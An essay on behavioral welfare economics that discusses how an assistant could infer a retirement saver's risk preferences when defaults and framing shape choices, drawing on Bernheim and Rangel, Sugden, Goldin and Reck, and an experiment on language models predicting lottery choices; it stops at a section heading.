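Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *f*), where *X* is the set of options and *f* is the frame. Write *C*(*X*, *f*) for whatever the person would choose there. Then *x* ranks above *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, if

*y* is not in *C*(*X*, *f*) for any situation in the domain where *X* contains both *x* and *y*.

*x* P\* *y* means that the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Bernheim and Rangel call P\* the unambiguous choice relation. It can be defined over all choice situations or only the welfare-relevant ones. If frames make no difference and the person's choices are consistent in the usual sense, P\* is the same as ordinary revealed preference.

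The definition depends on what counts as part of an option. If "the 20% fund, kept as the default" and "the 20% fund, picked from a list" were different options, no two choices would conflict, but none would help an assistant either, because an assistant that picks the fund itself can't deliver "the 20% fund, picked by the saver". Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is still red if an adviser buys it, so its color belongs to the option, while the time of the decision belongs to the frame. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives the example of a man who orders either a sandwich or a salad for next week's lunch, depending on whether he is hungry when he orders. Anyone ordering for him needs to know which he would rather have, so Bernheim treats his hunger when ordering as a frame.

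P\* can never be circular. Suppose it ranked fund A above B, B above C, and C above A, and the person was offered all three. They wouldn't choose B with A available, C with B available, or A with C available. But they have to choose something, so the circular ranking is impossible. This matters because an adviser with circular rankings could recommend swapping A for C, C for B, and B for A, and charge a fee each time.

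The proof requires the menu of three funds to be in the domain, so Bernheim and Rangel assume that the domain includes every finite menu in at least one frame. Suppose someone choosing between two funds at a time takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices alone rank the funds in a circle. If the person picks A when all three are on offer, A and C become unranked, because the person has now chosen each when the other was available. This removes the circle and leaves A ranked above B, and B above C. Nobody observes every menu, so an economist has to fill in the missing choices with a model of the person's behavior.

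P\* also never overrules a choice in the domain. If the saver picks the 20% fund from some menu, no other fund on that menu can rank above it, because that would require the saver never to pick the 20% fund when the other is available. No rule that avoids overruling choices can rank more pairs than P\* does. If a rule puts *x* above *y* where P\* does not, the person must have chosen *y* at some point when *x* was available, and the rule overrules that choice.

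The tradeoff is that P\* often can't rank two options. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing could be best for the shopper, who chose it from the full shelf. Strawberry could also be best, since the shopper takes it in every simpler case and may have found thirty flavors overwhelming. The choices alone don't show which is better, and P\* leaves the two unranked.

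### The saver in three frames

Suppose the saver's plan offers four funds, with 20%, 50%, 70% and 80% in shares. The saver stays in the 20% fund when it is the default, and in the 80% fund when that is the default. When there is no default and the saver must choose, they pick the 70% fund. Suppose also that, if the plan offered fewer of these funds, the saver would still keep either default and, with no default, would take whichever fund was closest to 70%.

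The table shows which fund in each pair ranks higher, depending on which choices the assistant counts.

| Pair of funds | All three frames | Without the 20% default | Only the choice with no default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | Unranked | 50% | 50% |
| 20% and 70% | Unranked | 70% | 70% |
| 20% and 80% | Unranked | 80% | 80% |
| 50% and 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% and 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
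| 70% and 80% | Unranked | Unranked | 70% |

With all three frames in the domain, the assistant learns only that the 50% fund is worse than the 70% and 80% funds. It can't rank the 20% fund against the others, because the saver kept that fund when the other three were available but would choose any of them over it if there were no default.

Suppose the assistant learns that the saver never opened the letter about the 20% default, and removes that choice from the welfare-relevant domain. The 20% fund then ranks below the other three. The assistant can say that moving from 20% to either 70% or 80% would be an improvement, but not which of the two is better. If the saver also ignored the letter about the 80% default, only the choice with no default remains, and the ranking is complete. From best to worst, it is 70%, 80%, 50%, 20%.

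Removing a different choice would change the result. The saver may have rushed the choice with no default on a busy first day at work. If the assistant removes that choice and keeps the two with defaults, the saver never picks 70% in the remaining choices, so the definition ranks both 20% and 80% above it. The saver never picks 50% either, so the definition ranks 50% above 70% and also 70% above 50%. This contradiction shows that the domain no longer contains all the menus the framework requires, so the assistant should not rely on any of these rankings.

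An economist can also use conflicting choices to put limits on what a change is worth. In Bernheim's example, the lowest price a person will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5, depending on the frame. Owning the object is then worth between $3 and $5 to them, and Bernheim would not try to narrow that range.

The portfolio rule gives similar limits for the saver, if we are willing to assume that it applies. Treat each of the saver's three choices in turn as their ideal equity share, and calculate what moving $50,000 from the 20% fund to the 70% fund would be worth:

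- If the ideal is 70%, the move is worth about $540 a year.
- If the ideal is 80%, it is worth about $660 a year.
- If the ideal is 20%, it is as bad as losing about $1,900 a year.

The assistant can't even tell whether the move would help when all three frames are in the domain. Removing the 20% default reduces the uncertainty to about $120 a year.

The assistant has much less evidence about the saver in the running example, since it has seen only one frame. If it removes the 60 months at 20%, it has no choices between funds left. For people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who can decide well. They acknowledge that this is a form of paternalism. An assistant that did the same for an inattentive saver would no longer rely on that saver's choices.

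### What justifies removing a choice

Bernheim and Rangel would disregard a choice if the person misperceived the options. The person might have noticed only a few of them, forgotten something relevant, forecast the consequences wrongly, or been slow to learn from experience. Evidence of the misperception has to come from outside the choice itself. Suppose someone picks one option when they hear both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. We can't tell from the two choices alone which is the better guide. If we learn that the room was dark, or that the person is blind, we have good reason to trust the choice they made after hearing everything.

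A more familiar example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, though they know traffic comes from the right. Their mistake isn't evidence that they want to be hit. In the saver's case, an unopened letter, five years without a login or a failed comprehension check could justify removing the 20%.

Bernheim separates judgments about outcomes from judgments about how to get them. In one example, Norma chooses a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, but it contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. Her mistake is about what the box contains, not which fruit she likes. Similarly, someone saving for retirement can be wrong about what a fund will deliver without being wrong about how much they dislike losses.

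Removing a choice from the analysis doesn't imply that it was a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel call it a mistake only if the person's other, sound choices contradict it.

Bernheim and Rangel give two reasons not to favor a choice just because it is more common. An analyst can count situations in many ways, and people may decide best in a rare situation. The saver's 60 months at 20% in shares don't necessarily outweigh the one afternoon they chose 70%, because the day the plan made them choose could be the only day they thought about shares.

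An assistant also cannot settle the matter by having the saver choose which of their choices should count. Bernheim and Rangel treat that as another choice, made in its own frame, and giving it priority would also need a justification. The saver's answer may still be useful evidence of what they understood.

When the evidence is limited, Bernheim and Rangel propose treating a choice as provisionally suspect and checking how the conclusions change without it, as in the table. An assistant should apply the same standard to both defaults, so if it excludes the 20% default because the saver ignores letters, it needs a reason to keep the 80% default.

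### Whether a model of the saver would do better

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call P\* "rather unhelpful" when applied to choices that depend on the frame. They contrast it with Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein's 2008 approach, which assumes that a person has one underlying preference and uses a model of how frames distort choices to infer it.

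A model that includes an adjustment cost can explain all three choices with one preference. Suppose the saver's ideal share is 70%, and their adjustment cost is at least the $540 they would gain in a year by leaving the 20% fund. They will keep both defaults but pick 70% when they have to choose, so the assistant can rank 70% first without discarding any of the choices.

Without a model of attention, P\* can also give a wrong answer. Suppose the 50% fund is always on the second page of the list and the saver never turns the page. The saver will never choose it, so P\* will rank it below funds the saver did choose, even if the saver would have liked it best. Seeing the same list in more frames wouldn't correct this. Bernheim and Rangel could remove these choices because the saver misperceived the menu, but only if someone knew which page the saver had read. So their framework also needs some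 account of attention, though not a complete theory of how the saver decides.

Bernheim accepts that a complete model is the better tool when there is good reason to believe it. His main concern is that a model can predict choices perfectly without settling what is good for the person. In his example, people choose the option with the highest score on one scale, *s*, from among those that pass a threshold on another, *u*. One economist says that *u* measures welfare and *s* measures how noticeable an option is, so people take the most noticeable option that is good enough. Another says the reverse, so people take the best of the options they notice. Both economists predict the same choices, but they would give a saver different advice.

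This is a strong argument against trusting a model just because it fits the data. It is weaker if the assistant has separate evidence of what the saver noticed, because that evidence could show which scale is which. The same evidence would help an assistant using P\* decide which choices to remove, so the two approaches are closer in practice than the dispute suggests.

Whether P\* is too coarse depends on how much frames affect choices. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as someone's choices approach those of a person with consistent preferences, P\* approaches ordinary revealed preference. If the default moved the saver only between 68% and 72%, P\* would not rank those shares against one another, but it would still rank all of them above 20%. P\* leaves so many shares unranked in the invented example because the saver's choices run from 20% to 80%.

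### The rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues have a deeper objection to removing mistakes, a practice they call "preference purification", a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. An economist finds that someone's choices are inconsistent, blames errors in reasoning, and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats the person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how such an agent would reason or why its preferences would be consistent.

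In one experiment, for example, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Loss aversion can explain the gap, but it doesn't show that either price is the mistake, and correcting the students' reasoning might not lead them to a single price.

Infante and colleagues develop the point with two imaginary people, Joe and SuperReasoner. Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner shares all of Joe's feelings but has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows what the cake would do for his mood and the fruit for his health. If those facts don't establish that one is better overall, he can follow his inclination toward whatever is at the front without making an error. Choices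 can therefore depend on the frame even when the reasoning is sound.

A perfectly informed saver might see that the 70% fund offers more money on average and the 20% fund offers more peace of mind, find that no fact settles which matters more, and stay with whichever fund the employer had picked. An assistant that attributed the difference in choices under the two defaults only to inattention would then be wrong.

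The objection doesn't apply everywhere. Infante and colleagues accept that a household paying more than it needs to for the same energy has probably made a mistake, because everyone can rank the tariffs by price. The same reasoning covers an employee who buys a health plan that costs more in every case. Two funds with different amounts of risk have no such agreed ranking.

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, a defense of his 2018 book, Sugden concedes that P\* itself requires no inner rational agent, since it allows a person's choices to remain inconsistent. He also says the earlier description of P\* as unhelpful was unfair. He instead criticizes the removal of choices, using an experiment that Bernheim ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi.

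People in that experiment said how much two descriptions of the same investment were worth to them today. One description stated the final payment, and the other stated the rate of return. For example, $1,000 growing at 6% a year for 12 years becomes about $2,012, so someone who understands compound interest should value the two descriptions equally. When people who didn't understand it gave different values, the researchers treated the value based on the final payment as correct.

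Sugden objects that the final payment and the rate are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. The researchers' approach assumes that Norma, an example he borrows from Bernheim, first works out what she will receive and then decides how much she minds waiting. If she has no training in finance, she probably doesn't think in those two steps. He finds it somewhat elitist to infer from her ignorance of economists' mathematics that she has made a mistake in her everyday decisions.

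According to Sugden, Bernheim replies that Norma cares only about how much money she pays and receives, and when. Sugden answers that one could equally say she cares about the rate of return. But people pay for their retirement with dollars, and someone who doesn't know what a rate will produce is missing information about what they will be able to buy. Bernheim has also suggested checking whether people given the rate would pay to learn the final sum, while people given the final sum would pay nothing to learn the rate. If so, there would be good reason to prefer the answer based on the final sum.

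An assistant faces the same problem when it describes a fund. If a saver rejects "70% in shares" but accepts "a loss of about $10,500 if shares fall by 30%", the second description includes more of what the saver needs to know, but it also draws attention to losses. A description of the likely gain would be just as accurate and might produce a third answer. Evidence that the saver misunderstood the first description can justify setting aside that answer, but the answers to the other descriptions may still conflict.

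Philosophers have tried to defend preference purification without assuming an inner agent. Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives Sugden's criticism if economists rethink what makes someone's preferences worth respecting. As Sugden describes it, these are the preferences a person would reach through ideal, well-informed reasoning from their present interests. He replies that those interests may depend on the frame as much as the choices do.

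Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, distinguishes procedural rationality (roughly, how a person reasons) from structural rationality (roughly, whether the person's attitudes fit together). An economist could judge preferences by structural rationality without claiming that some hidden reasoner produces them. That answers the charge of bad psychology, but incoherent attitudes can usually be made coherent in several ways. Someone who prefers a 70% fund on Monday and a 20% fund on Tuesday, with nothing new to consider, could become consistent by giving up either preference.

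Hausman has also defended purification, and in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues argue that his defense relies on an inner rational agent too. The definition of an improvable choice that Bernheim and others now use partly answers this objection, because it compares the saver with a perfect optimizer without assuming there is one inside the saver. But the definition requires the saver's aims to rank the outcomes. If those aims don't rank 20% against 70%, neither choice is improvable.

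### If there is no settled preference to find

Sugden thinks context influences even people's sense of what matters in life. After a market crash, the saver might think carefully and choose 40% in shares because security seems most important. After a good decade, they might think just as carefully and choose 80% because they want to retire early. Neither choice shows inattention or a misunderstanding, so the assistant has no reason to disregard either choice.

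Bernheim largely agrees about the psychology. He calls "true preferences" a fiction and thinks people weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have a reason to, such as a decision, and may weigh them differently on different occasions. He sees this as a reason to use a rule that can leave options unranked. An assistant using P\* would not rank 40% against 80% for this saver, but could still rule out a fund that the saver always rejected in favor of one of those two.

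The disagreement is then about how often this happens. P\* will lead to useful advice if careful choices mostly agree once an assistant removes the careless ones, but removing choices will achieve little if the careful ones vary just as much. Observing what people choose when they are paying attention would help settle this, but the argument about inner agents can't settle it.

Bernheim had earlier argued for relying on choices even if people do have settled feelings about their lives. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008), he describes someone who splits a sum of money equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty. This person might be happier if somebody else imposed an unequal split in their favor. No choice could reveal that, because choosing the unequal split, or choosing to let someone else impose it, would make them feel guilty.

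Similarly, a saver might pick the 20% fund because they would blame themselves for a large loss, yet be happier in the 70% fund if an assistant had put them there without asking. We can't tell this saver from one who simply dislikes risk by looking only at their choices. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this difficulty by defining welfare in terms of choice, so they don't have to uncover hidden feelings. Anyone who thinks welfare consists of how people feel has little reason to accept that definition.

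By 2016, Bernheim had a different reason for relying on choices. He argues that they express people's judgments about their own well-being, and that people make those judgments in order to select something, as an adviser does. A question about happiness serves a different purpose, and people can interpret it in various ways. At a party, Norma may choose soda because she has to drive home, but still say that wine would make her happier because her answer doesn't take the drive into account.

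Bernheim still sees a use for such answers as evidence of what people would choose if they understood their options, so the judgment still rests on choices. For example, if a saver says they lie awake when markets fall, that could help an assistant predict which fund they would pick after learning about all four.

### Opportunity instead of welfare

Sugden would stop trying to work out what is best for the saver. He writes for citizens who are deciding what they want from markets and governments, and he thinks they have reason to want more opportunities, whatever they later do with them. His example is a 30-year-old comparing pension plans. Other things being equal, a larger pension is better, and the 30-year-old doesn't need to know yet whether they will spend it on a cruise, on care in old age or on finding homes for stray dogs. A financial adviser can recommend the larger pension without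 judging any of these uses.

Under this approach, an assistant doesn't have to decide which choices reveal the real person. It can help the saver by making sure they know about the other funds and by making it easier to move between them. Both steps expand what the saver can do, even if they stay at 20%.

Opportunity is less useful for ranking the funds themselves. Sugden's comparison between pensions holds other things equal, but a saver in the 70% fund would have more to spend than one in the 20% fund in good times and less in bad ones. Sugden's approach suggests leaving the decision to the saver, but an employer that sets a default still has to pick a fund for everyone who doesn't decide. It can't tell which fund offers those people the better range of opportunities without knowing how much risk they would accept.

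## Recovering preferences when the default moves choices

An employer that sets a default fund has to guess how much risk its employees would accept. If it has changed the default, it can use their choices to improve that guess. Suppose a plan offers only two funds, one with 20% in shares and one with 60%. 80% of new employees hold the 60% fund when it is the default, but only 40% do when the 20% fund is the default. The 80% and 40% figures can't both be the proportion of employees who want 60% in shares.

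### What two defaults reveal

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020), Goldin and Reck developed the method that Choukhmane and de Silva adapted for default funds. The method identifies consistent choosers from those who went against the default. Here, 40% of employees moved into the 60% fund when it wasn't the default, and 20% left it when it was. Consistent choosers are therefore 60% of employees, and 40/60, or 67%, of them prefer the 60% fund.

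For any two options, let Y1 be the proportion of people who choose A when A is the default, and Y0 the proportion who choose A when it is not. Then

share of consistent choosers who prefer A = Y0 / (Y0 + 1 − Y1).

Everyone else, Y1 − Y0 or 40% of employees here, takes whichever fund is the default.

Averaging the 80% and the 40% would give 60%, which is harder to interpret. The average counts half of the people who follow the default as wanting each fund, which pulls any majority toward 50%. *The Analysis of Survey Data with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2019) shows that the usual practice of randomizing a question's wording and pooling the answers has the same defect, and that the result generally does not measure anything useful.

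### What the formula assumes

As in Choukhmane and de Silva's study, employees under the two defaults must have similar tastes. The formula also requires that nobody rejects a fund because it is the default. Suppose 10% of employees do, perhaps because they distrust the employer. They hold the 60% fund when the default is 20% and the 20% fund when the default is 60%, so the formula wrongly counts them as consistent both times. Without them, 30% of employees consistently choose the 60% fund and 10% consistently choose the 20% fund, so the correct answer is 75%. Including such employees always moves the result toward 50%, so 67% is still a valid minimum for the share of consistent choosers who prefer the 60% fund.

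The formula removes only the mistakes that the default causes, so it also assumes that consistent choosers want what they choose. A saver who wrongly believes that one bad year could wipe out a fund with 60% in shares will pick the 20% fund under either default, and the formula will count that choice as a preference.

Recovering preferences also requires that the default not change what people want, and two experiments are relevant to the earlier doubts about this. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2022) found that people's willingness to accept a default depends partly on how closely their interests match those of whoever set it, which suggests that they treat it as information. But people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice, so trust in the employer's knowledge probably doesn't fully explain why they accept defaults.

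The other experiment, on lotteries, raises a different doubt, about whether people who pay attention choose consistently. In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020), 31% of subjects who chose between two lotteries with no default, and gave a clear reason, said they wanted the largest reward. When one lottery was the default and the menu included a decoy, 68% gave that reason, and only one person mentioned convenience. The decoy may account for part of the change. Still, most people who kept the default seem to have thought about their choice and weighed the lotteries differently because of the presentation. If a default fund had the same effect on savers, paying attention would not be enough to make their choices consistent.

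### The people who follow the default

As with the default funds, the two sets of choices give only a range for the whole workforce. Between 40% and 80% of employees prefer the 60% fund, and narrowing that range requires an assumption about the preferences of those who follow the default.

Goldin and Reck show how much depends on this assumption, using data from the company in Madrian and Shea's study of automatic enrollment. When employees had to sign up for the 401(k) plan, 49.1% joined. When the company enrolled them unless they opted out, 85.9% participated. The consistent choosers are therefore 63.2% of employees (the 49.1% who signed up plus the 14.1% who opted out), and 77.7% of them prefer to be in the plan.

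| Assumption about employees who follow the default | All employees who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|
| None | 49% to 86% |
| They are no keener to enroll than consistent choosers | 49% to 78% |
| They have the same tastes as consistent choosers | 78% |
| They have the same tastes as consistent choosers of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| They follow the default because the choice matters less to them | 69% |

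All these estimates assume that nobody rejects enrollment because it is the default. Without that assumption, the data rule out only figures below 35%.

The 78% is probably too high. Employees earning more than $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning less than $20,000, and the consistent choosers among them were 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. People who follow the default therefore come disproportionately from groups that are less keen on the plan. Their reluctance may be sensible, since employees had to stay two years to keep the employer's contributions, and members of the groups that seemed least keen to enroll most often left before then.

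An employer could learn more by changing something that affects whether people follow the default but not what they want, such as the length of the form. Suppose that with a shorter form, 70% of employees hold the 60% fund when it is the default and 45% when it is not. Consistent choosers rise from 60% to 75% of employees. Those who prefer the 60% fund account for 5 of the extra 15 points, so people who needed the shorter form prefer the 20% fund by two to one. This is direct evidence about some of the people who used to follow the default, though the preferences of the 25% who still do may differ.

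The time people take to choose can also help. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, assume that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference, and that either default pushes an undecided person equally hard. An undecided person then takes the same time to accept either default, and anyone who prefers a fund accepts it faster than that when it is the default. Suppose that within ten seconds, 55% of employees accept the 60% fund when it is the default, and 45% accept the 20% fund when it is the default. These shares add up to 100%, so ten seconds is the undecided person's time, and 55% of employees truly prefer the 60% fund.

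In an experiment that also included a neutral version of the choice, this method predicted people's choices in the neutral version more accurately than earlier methods did. But it relies on response time, which requires a decision with a beginning and an end, so it can't be used on a fund that someone has left alone for 60 months.

### What it appears to cost to opt out

The best default for employees depends on more than what they prefer, because opting out may itself be a burden. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, studied this problem for the percentage of pay that employees contribute. They took the choice-based approach behind P\*. Because no data show one employee choosing in every frame, they used models of why people stay with a default, including the burden of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring (settling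 near a suggested number). They then compared defaults under different views of which choices should count.

The apparent costs of opting out in such models are large. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, fitted a model of this kind to data from one of the same companies. About 40% of employees behaved as if opting out were free. The rest behaved as if it cost an average of $3,386, for someone earning the median salary of $40,000. The average across all employees was $2,028.

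These costs depend on when people decide. A procrastinator may see an hour of forms as a huge burden today but readily agree to do them next month. Goldin and Reck calculate that some of the models used by Bernheim and colleagues in effect count only about 1% of the apparent cost as a real loss, or roughly $20 here. Suppose changing the contribution rate would be worth $1,000 to an employee. Opting out leaves them $1,028 worse off judged by today's decision, but $980 better off judged by the decision made in advance. If both decisions count, the analyst can't say whether opting out would help.

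The best default was less sensitive to these judgments. For the companies that Bernheim and colleagues studied, it was much the same across models, and tended to be the rate that led the fewest people to opt out. Goldin and Reck found that the best default was 6% of pay whatever fraction of the cost they counted. They call this a "fortunate coincidence", because the employer matched 50% of contributions up to 6% of pay, which makes that rate attractive to people with very different tastes. Employers don't pay a bonus for holding a particular percentage in shares, so a default fund has no equivalent of the 6% rate.

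### When nobody knows whether the cost counts

The agreement disappears if the employer can also require everyone to choose. Let *k* be the apparent cost of opting out and θ the fraction of it that really makes the person worse off. An employee leaves the default only if the gain is more than *k*, but actually loses only θ × *k* by leaving. Suppose that *k* is $2,000 and a better option is worth $500. The employee stays, and making them choose would change their welfare by

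$500 − θ × $2,000,

which is a gain if θ is below 25% and a loss if it is above. Goldin and Reck prove the general version. If θ is low enough for everyone, forcing a choice is the best possible policy, and if θ is high enough for everyone, it is the worst.

Behavior alone can't reveal θ. It is 1 if opting out takes as much effort as people's behavior implies, 0 if they never thought of opting out, and in between if they exaggerate the effort. Experiments by Blumenstock and colleagues pointed to mental effort and present bias, but an employer would still have to judge how much of that effort is a real loss.

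At the company Goldin and Reck examined, requiring a choice was better if θ was below 8%, or about $162 per employee. They suspect it is, because at $19 an hour, opting out would have to take more than eight hours to cost that much. The forms usually take less than one hour, though comparing the options takes longer. But requiring a choice is also riskier. Compared with giving everyone their preferred rate at no effort, the 6% default costs the median earner $160 to $200 a year whatever θ is, while requiring a choice costs anywhere from nothing if θ is 0 to $1,760 if θ is 1.

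The case for requiring a choice is also weaker if people choose badly. In the same model, once employees who choose for themselves save about 7% too little on average, some default is better than a required choice at any value of θ.

The 8% shouldn't be carried over to other settings. It comes from a model with apparent costs of about $2,000, while Choukhmane's estimate was around $250. An assistant that filled in the forms would change the calculation again by reducing the real cost of opting out.

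### One saver under one default

An employer can act on percentages because it sets one default for everyone. An assistant usually sees one saver under one default, and what it can learn depends on whether the saver moved. If the saver had left the 20% default for the 60% fund, the formula's assumptions would imply that they prefer the 60% fund. But the saver stayed, like 60% of employees in the invented plan. That 60% is made up of the 20% of employees who would hold the 20% fund under either default and the 40% who follow the default.

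So the chance that the saver is a consistent chooser who prefers the 20% fund is one in three. The chance that they would prefer the 60% fund is anywhere from zero to 67%, and it is 44% if people who follow the default have the same tastes as everyone else. Even an assistant that knew the workforce's figures exactly could guess the saver's preference only slightly better than chance.

### Borrowing from similar savers

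The assistant could narrow this down by looking at people who resemble the saver. Suppose half the workforce is lower-paid and half is higher-paid, and people who follow the default have the same tastes as consistent choosers on similar pay. The figures below average to the same 80% and 40%.

| | Lower-paid | Higher-paid |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the 60% fund when it is the default | 70% | 90% |
| Hold the 60% fund when the 20% fund is the default | 20% | 60% |
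| Consistent choosers | 50% | 70% |
| Consistent choosers who prefer the 60% fund | 40% | 86% |
| Chance that someone still in the 20% default prefers the 60% fund | 25% | 64% |

This improves on 44%. But an assistant that recommended the 60% fund to every higher-paid saver still in the default would be wrong about 36% of them, and one that left every lower-paid saver in the default would be wrong about 25%. More personal details would help only if they predicted tastes. At Alcoa, age, pay and other details explained about 4% of the variation in how employees invested.

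Smaller groups also make the estimates noisier. The formula's 67% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 savers under each default, and about 20 with 25. The comparison also needs savers whose defaults differ for reasons unrelated to their tastes. An assistant's users work for many employers, and a company may have chosen a bold default because its staff wanted one.

Those other savers may not have agreed to this use of their records, since connecting an account to get help with a budget isn't obviously consent to inferences about strangers. Asking them raises the same problem as the fund, because the default can affect their answer. Goldin and Reck use an invented example in which 40% of customers let a company use their data if they have to opt in, and 65% if they have to opt out. The formula implies that 53% of the consistent choosers are willing, but it doesn't measure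 what the other quarter of customers want. An assistant that relied on consent by default would treat inaction as a choice before it had begun to study inaction. If it relied only on people who opted in, it would learn most about those who pay attention, and the saver may not be one of them.

### Changing the default for one saver

The alternative is to observe the same saver under both defaults. An assistant could prepare a change of fund with 60% preselected, and another some months later with 20% preselected. A saver who accepted both would have shown that they follow defaults, but not which fund they prefer. A saver who chose the same fund both times would look like a consistent chooser, though someone picking at random would also do that half the time.

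The test itself can also change what a saver chooses. Goldin and Reck note that the order in which people see different frames may affect their choices. A saver who remembers picking 60% in March may pick it again in September to avoid contradicting themselves, or may pick 20% because the market has fallen. A preselected box in a conversation is also easier to reject than an employer's default, so a saver who rejects the assistant's suggestion both times might still never leave a default fund.

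Changing the actual default would be a closer test, but it would put the saver's money at risk. If the assistant moved the account to 60% for six months to see whether the saver objected, and shares fell by 30%, the saver would lose $6,000 more than in the 20% fund. Silence during those months would be no better evidence than it was during the previous 60. An assistant should not do this without permission, but a saver who has agreed to the experiment is likely to watch the account more closely than before, making it a poor test of inattention. Agreeing in advance to occasional questions with varied wording is much less of a burden on the saver, but it tests how they answer questions rather than whether they look at the account.

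A new job can change the default without an experiment. If the saver's next employer uses the 60% fund as its default and the saver moves to 20% within a month, that one change is better evidence of caution than five years in the old fund. If the saver stays at 60%, they will have kept two very different funds, and the assistant should stop treating either as their choice.

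## What language models learn from choices and from words

An assistant that can't learn much from an untouched account could ask the saver to choose between gambles, or to describe in their own words how much risk they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested which gives a language model more information.

### Thirteen choices or a written prompt

Each subject made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. They then made 13 more similar choices. Subjects had reason to take care, because their bonus could depend on an agent's decisions as well as their own. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the later choices twice, once from the earlier choices alone and once from the prompt alone. The analysis covers 267 US adults and excludes six people whose prompts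 were uninformative and 23 who seemed to have pasted text into theirs.

| Basis for the prediction | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The advantage of choices over prompts is statistically reliable but small, at less than half a question out of 13. Given the choices, Claude also did no better than the standard model, which has one γ per person and some random error.

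The 65% is high because some questions were easy. In two of the 13 questions, one lottery was better in every respect or had a much higher average payoff, and Claude predicted 99% of the answers to those two from the earlier choices. On the harder questions, it got about 70% right from choices and 66% from prompts.

Two earlier choices worked as well as a prompt if they came from the harder questions. Two choices from easy questions raised the match rate only from 65% to 68%, because nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way.

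The same applies to questions for the saver. If an assistant wants to know whether the saver's γ is 2.5 or 9.3, offering an even chance of ending up with $60,000 or $42,000 instead of a certain $50,000 is useless, because the saver would refuse in either case. If the worse outcome is $46,000 instead, a saver with a γ of 2.5 accepts and one with a γ of 9.3 still refuses.

In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) proved that random questions will eventually identify a person's risk aversion, and found in simulations that well-designed questions do so much faster. The proof assumes that the person's true risk aversion is on a finite list of candidates and that they always answer optimally. The method weighs the candidates instead of eliminating them, so a careless answer may do limited damage. A tendency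 to refuse small bets would be more serious, because every answer would bias the assistant's estimate in the same direction.

### Why the prompts did worse

People seem to have left useful information out of their prompts. The prompts Claude wrote averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. Claude's prompts used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often, while people more often wrote "highest" and "chance". Claude's prompts predicted almost as well as the choices themselves, so the information can be put into words, but the skill of the writer matters. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote did no better than people's, though it predicted 74% of choices when it used Claude's prompts.

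Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, prompts worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People who often reversed their preferences in the way Allais described were harder to predict. Each additional reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for prompts and 2.6 for choices. Among people with no reversals, neither source was clearly better, possibly because a person who follows expected utility has less to describe.

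Subjects also chose which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, a rate the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. Most people chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that they misjudged which would do better. An assistant would therefore learn little by asking a user whether to rely on their words or their past choices.

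Predictions from choices differed from predictions from prompts on about a quarter of the questions. Given both choices and prompts, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Every question had two options, so exactly one prediction was right in each conflict. Claude's overall match rates therefore imply that the prediction from choices was right in about 56% of conflicts, so Claude favored the less accurate source.

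Ellis and Huang connect the difference to how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, but the experiment did not test this. Whatever the cause, two assistants with the same information about a saver could give different advice. If the saver says they are comfortable with risk but has stayed in a default fund with 20% in shares, an assistant may be right to give more weight to their words, because staying in a default fund is much weaker evidence than 13 paid choices.

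### What a match rate leaves out

An agent in this experiment succeeded by matching what the subject did later, including any mistakes. If a subject reversed their preference between two equivalent pairs of lotteries, the agent got credit for predicting the reversal, whether it reflected taste or error. An agent that instead picked the lottery the subject would have chosen after careful thought could lose credit. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it may be unclear what people truly prefer when their words and choices diverge, for example because of present bias.

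The experiment also had no defaults, so every recorded choice required the subject to pick a lottery. If the screen had preselected one lottery in each pair and moved on after a minute, a subject who left the room would still have produced 13 "choices". An agent that learned to predict the preselected lottery would then have matched the next 13 perfectly without learning anything about the subject's attitude to risk.

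The later questions were also close variations on the earlier ones. The experiment is good evidence that a few active choices can indicate how someone will make similar ones, but it doesn't show that a model can infer from a retirement account what its owner wants.

### Why behavior alone can't separate aims from errors

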